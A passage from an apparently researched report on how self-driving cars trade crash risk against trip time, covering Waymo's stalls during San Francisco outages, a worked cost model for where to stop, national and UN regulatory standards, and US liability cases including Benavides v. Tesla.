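City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city admits that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. But they show that suspending the service did not clear the streets, since reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

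### When every car asks for help at once

Philip Koopman, the engineer who questioned the assumptions behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, told Newsday that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Requesting help is a sensible default when one car cannot determine how to proceed, but it works badly when the same event leaves hundreds of cars needing help.

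A team of assistants who can answer 40 requests a minute can keep up with 600 cars if each car asks for help once in every 20 minutes of driving, which produces 30 requests a minute. If each car asks once in every 10 minutes, the fleet would generate 60 requests a minute, and a backlog builds until only 400 cars are still moving and the other 200 are stopped in traffic, each for about five minutes. A request that makes sense on an ordinary day can therefore be a mistake during a blackout, when cars ask more often.

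The exchange rate of 4 million minutes per crash gives a rough idea of when to ask. With a ten-second wait and two vehicles behind, three people lose a total of half a minute, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the crash risk by more than 1 in 8 million. With a five-minute wait and ten vehicles behind, eleven people lose a total of 55 minutes, so asking has to lower the risk by more than about 1 in 73,000.

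Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Waymo told the city that it had also trained more hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritizing urgent problems. Fewer requests mean fewer human checks at dark junctions, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars handle those junctions well enough alone.

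The changes also apply only to dark signals. In an earthquake, the mobile network might fail too, and then cars could not request help at all. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle that case.

### More stoppages in 2026

Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets again in 2026 for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, and had to be towed.

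On 18 November, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo's recall in May had dealt with the opposite fault, cars that slowed for a flooded lane but might not stop. Stopping at the water is much safer than driving into it, but the car then needs somewhere to go so that it does not block traffic.

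Waymo's handling of the fleet improved in one respect. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. Having fewer cars on the road meant fewer could get stuck, but it also meant refusing trips to people who wanted them.

### Pricing a stop by its place

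To choose well among these options, an objective needs a cost of stopping that varies from place to place:

cost = *D* × crash risk + delay + stranding + obstruction

Here *D* is the crash penalty, and the crash risk covers the manoeuvre and the time the car is stopped. Delay is the time the passenger loses. Stranding is the extra harm of leaving the passenger where the car stops. Obstruction is the time everyone else loses.

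Suppose a car develops a sensor fault, and another vehicle needs 30 minutes to collect the passenger. With *D* at 4 million minutes and invented values for the rest, the costs in minutes might be:

| Option | Crash risk × *D* | Delay | Stranding | Obstruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane, busy street | 120 | 30 | 10 | 150 | 310 |
| Stop in the lane, quiet street | 4 | 30 | 10 | 3 | 47 |
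| Pull over at a kerb 150 metres ahead | 12 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Continue slowly to the destination | 80 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 105 |

On the busy street, the car should pull over to the kerb. On the quiet street, pulling over gains only five minutes, so the car should stop where it is if there is any doubt about its steering.

On the same figures, a car should be very reluctant to move after a collision. Moving from the busy lane to the kerb saves 268 minutes. If moving would seriously injure anyone under the car, that saving is not worth the risk once the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 in 15,000. After an impact with anything that might be a person, the chance is nearly always higher than that. Waiting one more minute in the lane for a remote assistant to look through the cameras adds only about 9 minutes to the total, so the check is well worth making, provided the assistant answers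 within that minute.

Delay, stranding and obstruction need separate penalties. If a designer used one penalty for all three and raised it to keep cars from blocking ambulances, the higher penalty would also discourage a car from stopping when its brakes are failing or when someone may be underneath it. A company that hears mainly from its passengers may set the penalty for obstruction too low, because obstruction harms other people.

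Obstruction needs a separate value for emergency vehicles. If a minute of an ambulance's time counts as 1,000 ordinary minutes, the 40 minutes lost in December count as 40,000, far more than anything in the table. The risk of such a delay is also highest when cars are most likely to stall. In the 24 hours from the morning of the power cut, San Francisco's fire department received 58 per cent more calls than on an average day. The value should therefore rise when the car detects a siren or the city sends a message to keep clear. It should also rise when other cars from the fleet have stopped nearby, because a second stalled car may close a road that the first left passable.

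A designer may want to forbid stopping in the worst places, such as railway crossings and fire station exits. A very large penalty works better than an absolute ban, because a car that loses power on a crossing still has to choose between braking and rolling clear.

The car should take these consequences into account long before anything goes wrong. If driving through the fireworks traffic carries a 5 per cent chance of a stall that loses 300 minutes, the expected loss is 15 minutes, so a detour of up to 15 minutes is worthwhile. A car that is low on charge should go to a charger before it enters the queue.

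## The standard of driving that regulators require

Major regulators' laws describe acceptable driving in words, usually by comparing the vehicle with a human driver, forbidding certain outcomes or putting human life first. No major regulator has specified how much added crash risk is acceptable for each minute saved. The wording still affects trip time, because it determines how much risk a company may take to keep its vehicles moving.

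### The careful and competent driver in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if it can do so safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Under the second definition, a car may qualify even though it will occasionally break a traffic law.

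The Act leaves the meaning of "acceptably safe" to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make Britain's roads safer overall, taking all traffic into account.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already judges human driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver. This standard is stricter than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If such people did 5 per cent of all driving and crashed ten times as often as careful drivers, the average crash rate would be 45 per cent higher than that of careful drivers. A vehicle that only matched the average would then fall well short of the legal standard.

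In effect, the comparison caps risk at the level of good human driving. In the two-plan example, the company could choose the fast plan only if a careful driver's risk on the same trip was at least 2 in a million.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, considered three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident, and anything safer than the average driver. The people they consulted disagreed, and some thought all three were too low. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft statement, proposes the careful and competent driver. It rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one and because it would probably delay vehicles that could make the roads safer. It also rejects a numerical target, such as a percentage cut in collisions, because early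 fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it.

The draft instead lists ten principles for how vehicles should behave, such as obeying traffic law, keeping smooth control, anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. It does not rank them, so it does not settle which principle prevails when, for example, a car can give a cyclist enough room only by crossing a solid line.

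None of the ten mentions trip time or traffic flow. Flow may still count in practice, because Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles, and examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation.

The scheme is not yet fully working. The Act became law in May 2024, but the section with the test of safe and legal driving did not take effect then. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the Act, the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* sets the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

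### Speeding, mounting the pavement and edging forward

In November 2018, in their first consultation on automated vehicles, the Law Commissions asked whether designers should ever program a vehicle to do things that the rules of the road normally forbid. They asked about three:

- mounting the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic flowing
- exceeding the speed limit within the margin that police usually tolerate, which police guidance puts at 10 per cent plus 2 mph
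- edging through a group of pedestrians, so that anyone who does not move faces some chance of injury.

Different forms of objective give different answers to the question about pavements. A ranking that puts safety first, then access for emergency vehicles, then traffic law, then flow would let a vehicle drive onto the pavement to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass, but not to keep traffic moving. A weighted sum could allow all three, because a long enough queue would outweigh the danger to people on the pavement.

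The draft principles require vehicles to follow traffic law, speed limits and the Highway Code. The Code allows drivers onto the pavement in an emergency but advises against mounting the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. The draft mentions no tolerance for speeding. That seems right, because police allow a margin partly for inexact speedometers and wandering attention, while a computer can hold a speed very closely. Programming the margin into a fleet would effectively raise a 70 mph limit to 79 mph.

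Whether a vehicle may edge forward is harder to settle. The draft's duty to be considerate around pedestrians seems to rule it out, but careful human drivers sometimes do it, so that duty and the comparison with a careful human driver may lead to different conclusions.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the two closely related texts as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The first suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the second is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale.

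Neither text directly governed driving in late 2026. Each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt the global regulation. According to a United Nations notice (2026), Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted six months after 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

As a general concept, the rules require safety at least equivalent to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, also quotes an unconditional requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This second requirement is close to the promise in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, because it excludes collisions that other people cause. Careful human drivers do cause a few collisions in a lifetime,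 so a vehicle could be as safe as they are and still violate the second requirement.

A company shows compliance mainly through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A single collision caused by the system is therefore more likely to lead to a report and a revised safety case than to automatic failure.

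This flexibility makes the human benchmark rather loose. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the competent and careful driver standard, without presuming that any one method is better. One company might model an alert driver's reaction time while another compares crash rates. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects to relying on a hypothetical driver without objective criteria that a regulator can check. The Dutch vehicle authority has considered a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

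The UN rules require a vehicle to avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to explain what that means. A vehicle may still join a motorway, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across traffic, even though other drivers then have to adjust their speed. Taking four minutes longer to cross a city because of extra care would hardly count as unreasonable disruption, but stopping in a junction for several minutes might. The passengers' own trip time is not a separate part of the test.

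### Human life first in the European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has governed the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022. It mixes all the main forms of objective except an explicit price:

- A vehicle must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it drives.
- It must give "the highest priority to the protection of human life".
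- It must adapt to traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow, in a "safety oriented way".
- Its overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

If the priority for human life were the only requirement, every car would have to stay parked, as under any strict ranking that puts safety first. The comparison with manual driving prevents this by defining "unreasonable risk" as an increase over the risk of manual driving. This limit works like one of Wongpiromsarn's thresholds for rulebooks.

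A footnote to the regulation suggests a level for the overall risk, 1 death in 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. If one serious crash in ten is fatal, the fast plan has 6 deaths in 10 million hours and the careful plan 2.5, so neither would meet it. A rate per hour also rewards delay, which a rate per trip or per kilometre does not. If the careful plan's passengers also sat for 36 minutes in a perfectly safe place, each trip would take an hour and the rate would fall to 1 death in 10 million hours, but the number of deaths would stay the same.

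The EU text is more specific about emergencies. If a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics or prioritise its occupants over people outside. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, the regulation limits jerk to 5 m/s³, the figure Uber used in Tempe, but lets the vehicle exceed it in an emergency.

The regulation's rule on what to do after a crash is weaker. The vehicle must aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition. The Cruise car in San Francisco did roughly that while a pedestrian was underneath it. The regulation requires confirmation of safety before normal driving resumes, but the vehicle's own checks can provide it, and the Cruise software had misread the impact.

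The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added stricter rules for cars that park themselves. They may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path, while other automated vehicles must avoid only reasonably foreseeable ones. An almost absolute duty to avoid collisions makes sense in a car park, where a car can stop within a few metres and driving slowly adds little time. The amendment also begins to lift the cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, first for parking systems, but robotaxis remain under it.

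### German priorities and the human who can permit an exception

Germany wrote its priorities into law before the EU did. In 2017 a government ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving. The first made safety the main purpose of automated driving and greater mobility a further one. Koopman and Widen (2024), *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quotes the second, which allows licensing only if the technology promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks.

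The commission also set rules for cases that the balance does not decide. It put human life above animals and property, and prohibited choosing between potential victims by age, sex or physical condition. It allowed designers to program vehicles to reduce the number of injuries in general, but said that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who have no part in creating them. That last rule fits Kauppinen's judgement about the students who raced into the road.

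Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, requires a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that takes account of the importance of what is at stake, with human life first and no weighting by personal characteristics. This ranking applies when some harm is unavoidable, so it does not require the vehicle to stay parked to avoid an ordinary risk.

The same law requires vehicles to obey traffic rules but allows approved exceptions. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a person called the technical supervisor, who may approve the manoeuvre if it would not endanger road safety. A car blocked by a delivery van on a road with a solid line would therefore stop and request approval to pass.

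This places some value on keeping the car moving, since otherwise it could just wait for the van to leave. It also leaves the decision to bend a rule to a person. But a problem affecting the whole fleet could overwhelm the supervisors, as the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants.

### Unreasonable risk and the American recall

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated driving system must drive, and manufacturers do not need federal approval of its driving before putting it on the road. The federal government regulates its driving mainly afterwards, through recalls. The 1966 motor vehicle safety law requires manufacturers to fix safety defects without charge and defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of crashes, death and injury. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which can also investigate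 and order a recall.

In an important 1975 case about General Motors wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a defect under that law can be shown by a significant number of failures in normal use. "Significant" means more than a trivial number and depends partly on how dangerous the failure is. NHTSA did not have to prove the engineering cause. The court also interpreted "unreasonable" as calling for a common-sense weighing of safety against economic cost. The test is therefore a balance of risks, but it applies to a particular defect, usually shown by a pattern of failures.

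A single failure can be stronger evidence of a wider defect when software causes it, because every vehicle with the same software may repeat the mistake in the same conditions, whereas a broken wheel may be the only bad one in its batch. The law is meant to prevent injuries, so a company can recall vehicles before anyone is hurt. Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's school-bus violations both led to recalls, although neither company knew of a resulting collision.

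The EU regulation uses "unreasonable risk" to describe a vehicle's overall risk compared with manual driving, whereas in American recall law the phrase can describe a single fault in a vehicle that is otherwise much safer than a human driver. A fleet with 80 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers could therefore pass the EU comparison and still need a recall in the United States.

The federal definition includes neither trip time nor traffic flow. A company could in principle argue that delay is a drawback of a remedy, but that argument would be weak if a software update could fix the fault without slowing most trips.

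The UN rules do not change this by themselves. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), countries in the agreement should begin their own process to incorporate a global regulation, and must give notice if they decide they cannot. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators accept as evidence. In February 2026 a member of Congress introduced a bill to clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

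### California's notices and permits

California regulates driving more directly, through permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). To deploy driverless vehicles, a company has had to certify that they are designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. This puts safety above traffic law, and traffic law above everything else, including trip time. A car could cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist, but not to get past a queue.

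California's procedure for moving violations assumed a human driver, which made it awkward to enforce traffic law against driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

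The notice carries no fine, so one illegal turn costs the company little. Notices are mainly useful as evidence, because a series of them can show the DMV that a fault is spreading or that a repair has failed. The department can restrict or suspend a permit if it finds the vehicles unsafe. Its ban on Waymo's freeway driving is an example of such a restriction.

The 2026 law also covers one part of traffic flow, the movement of emergency services. When officials send a message to keep clear of an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Such a limit would have helped during the 2025 power cut. The law sets no similar limit on how long a robotaxi may delay ordinary traffic.

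### Judging the overall record or each act

All these regimes allow some response to a repeated fault. They differ more in how they treat one bad act and a good overall record:

| Regime | One bad act | The overall record |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The regulator may investigate or impose a sanction | Ministers must assess the fleet's performance every year |
| UN rules | The company must report serious events | The safety case must show that the risk is not unreasonable |
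| European Union | Failing a required test can block approval | Overall risk must be no higher than with manual driving |
| Germany | A car must stop before breaking a rule to continue | The ethics rules require less harm than human driving causes |
| US recall law | One act can reveal a defect, even if nobody is hurt | A good record does not excuse a defect |
| California | Police may issue a notice | A good record does not cancel a notice |

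The argument for judging automated vehicles on their overall record is that doing so could save many lives. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander report an estimate by Kalra and Groves that introducing the vehicles when they are only slightly safer than existing traffic would prevent 500,000 more deaths over fifty years than a more cautious policy. On this view, a regulator that waits for faultless driving leaves people exposed to human drivers who crash more often.

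Koopman and Widen agree that automated vehicles should reduce total harm, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death is caused by a vehicle rolling through a stop sign.

In the school-bus example, adults have become safer while children at bus stops may be in more danger than before. Menon and Alexander also object that overall death counts ignore who bears the risk, and they ask whether the people who bear the new risk have agreed to it. They acknowledge that nobody asked pedestrians to consent to the risk from human drivers either, so a lack of consent cannot be a reason to reject only automated vehicles.

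A regulator can deal with much of this by comparing harm group by group. Under Britain's draft principles, for example, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. But figures for small groups are unreliable. And if a regulator tests 20 independent groups and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group will appear worse off when none is. A rise in one group's injuries is therefore a good reason to investigate, but may not be enough to justify banning the fleet.

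The stop-sign example needs a different answer, because pedestrians as a group are much safer and no smaller group need be worse off. But the company could prevent the remaining deaths by making its cars stop at the signs. An overall record compares the fleet with human drivers, while a recall in effect compares it with the same fleet after a repair. A fleet can pass the first comparison and fail the second, and it is fair to hold a company to the second because it can fix every car at once.

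Averages can also make automation appear responsible for safety gains that have other causes. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because its vehicles have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. These vehicles are more dangerous when they drive themselves than when a person drives them, but the benefit of emergency braking hides the difference. The choice of roads also affects the average. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous types of road.

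An overall record also takes a long time to build. Koopman and Widen cite a rate of one death per 192 million miles in the UK. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 576 million miles without a death, more than twice Waymo's driverless total through June 2026. Injuries are common enough for their rate to be compared sooner, but software updates keep changing the system being measured. Waymo's school-bus violations rose after an update, and years of good driving by earlier versions could not have ruled that out.

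A single act can reveal a bad policy much sooner, even when nobody is hurt. But a count of violations is misleading without the number of opportunities to commit them. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one stopped school bus in 1,000 and robotaxis pass one in 10,000. A robotaxi fleet that meets 100,000 stopped buses a year would commit ten violations, and each might make the news. Human drivers meeting the same number of buses would commit 100. Consumer Reports similarly wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, because crash counts alone do not show how safe a system is.

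The choice between the two approaches matters most when a regulator chooses a remedy. Judging each act is clearly right when a company can repair the fault while its cars keep driving, because the repair doesn't reduce the overall benefit. Suspending the fleet does reduce it, because many passengers will travel with human drivers instead. If people made all the same trips in human-driven cars, Waymo's crash record suggests that a suspension would lead to about one additional serious crash for every 5 million miles of robotaxi travel it replaced. The suspension would be worthwhile on safety grounds if the fault was likely to cause more than one serious crash over that distance. Banning the cars only from the places where the fault is dangerous can avoid most of the lost benefit.

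## How courts judge the trade-off after a crash

A court has to decide whether a company must pay for one person's injuries, whereas a regulator can look at a whole fleet. In the United States, an injured person can claim that someone was negligent, that the vehicle was defective, or both, though the details vary by state.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and harmed them as a result. Drivers owe this duty to anyone their driving might foreseeably hurt. Koopman and Widen note that a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse automatically counts as having fallen short of this duty.

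A product claim concerns the vehicle itself. A manufacturing defect, such as a badly fitted lidar, makes one vehicle differ from its design. A design defect affects every vehicle of the type, even when each works as intended. A company can also be liable for inadequate warnings. The objective is part of the design, so a complaint that a car gave too much weight to trip time would normally allege a design defect.

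### The Hand formula and the person at risk

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, and the loss it would cause, *L*:

care is owed when *B* < *P* × *L*

Judges usually tell jurors only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, but lawyers and economists often use the formula to explain what reasonable care means.

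In the two-plan example, the precaution is choosing the careful plan. *B* is $1.33 of the passenger's time and *P* is one in a million, so choosing the fast plan is negligent if the average loss from a serious crash is more than $1.33 million.

That calculation covers the whole trip, but the person hurt in a crash needs to identify only one precaution that would have prevented it. Suppose the careful plan's four minutes consist of 40 six-second delays, and one of them, beside a parked van with a cyclist approaching, accounts for a quarter of the risk the plan removes. Slowing there costs the passenger 3.3 cents' worth of time. If a crash would cause a $1 million loss, slowing prevents 25 cents of expected harm. The company is therefore negligent if the car does not slow beside the van, even though the careful plan as a whole costs more than it saves.

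The formula gives the cyclist's injuries the same weight whether the cyclist or someone else saves the time. But jurors do not have to follow it, and those who think it is wrong to trade a stranger's safety for a passenger's time can apply a stricter standard.

### A different setting as an alternative design

In design-defect cases, many states use a similar comparison called the risk-utility test. The injured person typically has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the vehicle was not reasonably safe without it. The comparison includes the alternative's cost, its effect on the vehicle's usefulness and any new dangers it would create.

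In a driving system, the alternative design might differ in only one number, such as a crash penalty or a braking threshold. The three invented braking settings from the discussion of needless stops show how the argument could go. With other drivers following closely, the reluctant setting missed 10 real hazards and led to 0.10 serious crashes, the middle setting missed 3 and led to 0.05, and the sensitive setting missed 1 and led to 0.11.

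Suppose a company chose the reluctant setting, and each more sensitive setting detects everything the less sensitive ones do. If all ten missed hazards led to crashes, seven victims could argue that the middle setting would have saved them. The middle setting is a strong alternative design because it also halves the total number of serious crashes. Two more victims would have to argue for the sensitive setting, and the company could fairly reply that it would have injured more people overall. None of the three settings would have helped the tenth victim.

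Marchant and Bazzi note that the alternative may be only a few changed lines of code, which cost almost nothing per vehicle. This makes such a claim look easier to prove than it should be, because the low cost leaves out the main drawback of a new threshold, its effect on every other trip. Jurors see one victim and the one change that would have helped, while engineers had to choose among many possible improvements before the crash. Marchant and Bazzi cite research in which this hindsight bias persisted even after a judge had warned jurors against it. A company's best answer is probably a record of pre-crash tests showing how the alternative setting would have affected everyone else.

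### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami heard arguments of this kind in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home on a two-lane road with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. His Model S ran through a stop sign at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

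In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) lists the three design defects that the plaintiffs alleged:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The proposed alternative was geofencing, which restricts a feature to approved areas.
- Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked for hands on the wheel, and the plaintiffs proposed a camera facing the driver.
- Automatic braking responded only to vehicles ahead in the car's own lane.

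Marquette University Law School reports that Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. Each time, McGee could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive.

The third alleged defect involves the same trade-off as the braking settings. The Model S had detected the Tahoe, but only in a data-gathering mode that could not operate the brakes. Tesla argued that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms, which could lead to other crashes and teach drivers to ignore warnings. It also argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. Florida law requires jurors to consider the state of the art when the car was made.

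On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury assigned the other 67 per cent to McGee. Marquette University Law School (2025) reports that Tesla must pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than cover the victims' losses.

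*Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by the defence law firm WSHB, identifies two central questions in the trial. One was whether Autopilot was defective because drivers could activate it in unsafe conditions and it monitored them poorly. The other was whether Tesla's public statements had suggested that Autopilot could do more than it safely could, which would support punitive damages. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how jurors would treat a braking threshold alone, and nobody in the case had to put a value on trip time.

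The size of the award is more directly relevant to the two plans. The jury set the damages for Benavides Leon's death at $35 million, $5 million more than the plaintiffs had requested. If we use that figure for *L* and ignore injuries, the fast plan is negligent when more than about one in 26 serious crashes is fatal. The threshold was one in nine with the government's value of $11.6 million.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which repeats the argument that wider automatic braking could cause rear-end crashes. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeal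 court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $127 million. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Many similar claims end without a verdict. Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). It also settled one over a fatal Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

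Marchant and Bazzi describe an earlier settlement involving a Cruise test car with an automated driving system. In San Francisco in December 2017, the car began to change lanes, then moved back, and a motorcyclist riding between two lanes ran into it. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled, so a company can bear the cost of a claim even when it is not legally at fault.

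### Judging the driving or the product

Koopman and Widen want courts to hold a "computer driver" to the same standard of care as a human one, and the manufacturer to be responsible for meeting it. If a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the family would have to prove how the car drove, but not which part of its software was at fault. Koopman and Widen argue that the fleet's good record would be no defence, since saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide.

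The practical case for using ordinary negligence in routine crashes is strong. A product claim against a complex driving system requires expensive experts, so a person with a broken wrist may be unable to afford one. Koopman and Widen would keep product claims available but consider negligence claims cheaper and more efficient for these crashes.

The German ethics commission of 2017 held that product liability should govern the harm caused by automated driving. One argument for this is that each manoeuvre follows from a policy used across the fleet, so a court should consider all of the policy's effects. Suppose a software change would prevent one crash of one kind but cause two of another. A court that examined only the driving in a crash of the first kind might find the company negligent for not making the change, but if it applied the risk-utility test, it could see that the change would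 do more harm than good.

A human standard can also be too lenient. On a dark road, lidar may detect a pedestrian whom no human driver could have seen, and product law can require the car to use that advantage. But product law may also be too lenient if courts judge cars by their average safety. Marchant and Bazzi mention one scholar's view that courts will find automated vehicles reasonably safe if tests show they are at least twice as safe as human-driven ones. That could leave the family in the red-light case with no claim.

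Allowing both kinds of claim seems best. The human standard would set a minimum that victims can enforce at low cost, and product law could require more where the technology allows. A careful person might follow either plan, so the human standard would mostly affect particular moments, such as the pass beside the parked van.

### Programming the vehicle to uphold its duty of care

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the question with Ford, would make the legal duty of care part of the vehicle's objective. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he proposes that an automated vehicle should uphold this duty to every road user and break traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. If a cyclist swerves into the car's lane, the car may cross a double yellow line when the oncoming lane is clear. If the oncoming lane is not clear, the car should do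 everything else it can to avoid the cyclist, but should not swerve into a driver who has done nothing wrong.

Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should be able to rely on others not to draw them into a crash. A car also cannot reliably predict who would be hurt in each possible collision, and a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability. In practice, the duty of care becomes simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which its creators also present as an interpretation of that duty, uses similar safety margins.

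However, engineers with a duty of care still have to weigh safety against trip time when they choose a reasonable speed. Passing parked cars at 20 mph and at 25 mph may both seem prudent, but 20 mph is safer and takes longer. On Hand's account, reasonable care is the result of weighing the two.

The proposal forbids scraping another vehicle to save someone's life, as does a strict ranking that puts avoiding at-fault collisions first. Gerdes is right that the outcomes of collisions are hard to predict, but sometimes one outcome is clearly much worse than another. Other dangers have no wrongdoer, such as a falling tree or a toddler running out. In those cases the car cannot resolve the conflict with "the person who created it", so it needs another rule.

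Koopman and Widen add that avoiding blame is different from being safe. In an example based on a real crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of a speeding vehicle because the lane markings required that vehicle to turn off. The vehicle went straight instead, and the robotaxi stopped in its path. The other driver was more at fault, but the robotaxi could have waited for the vehicle to pass. A duty of care can include allowing for foreseeable mistakes like this one. The designer has to decide how likely a mistake must be before the car waits a few seconds to guard against it.

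### An explicit price in front of a jury

A company that has put a price on crashes can use the calculation to show that it took the risk seriously. Jurors may instead see the calculation as proof that the company knowingly traded someone's safety for money or time.

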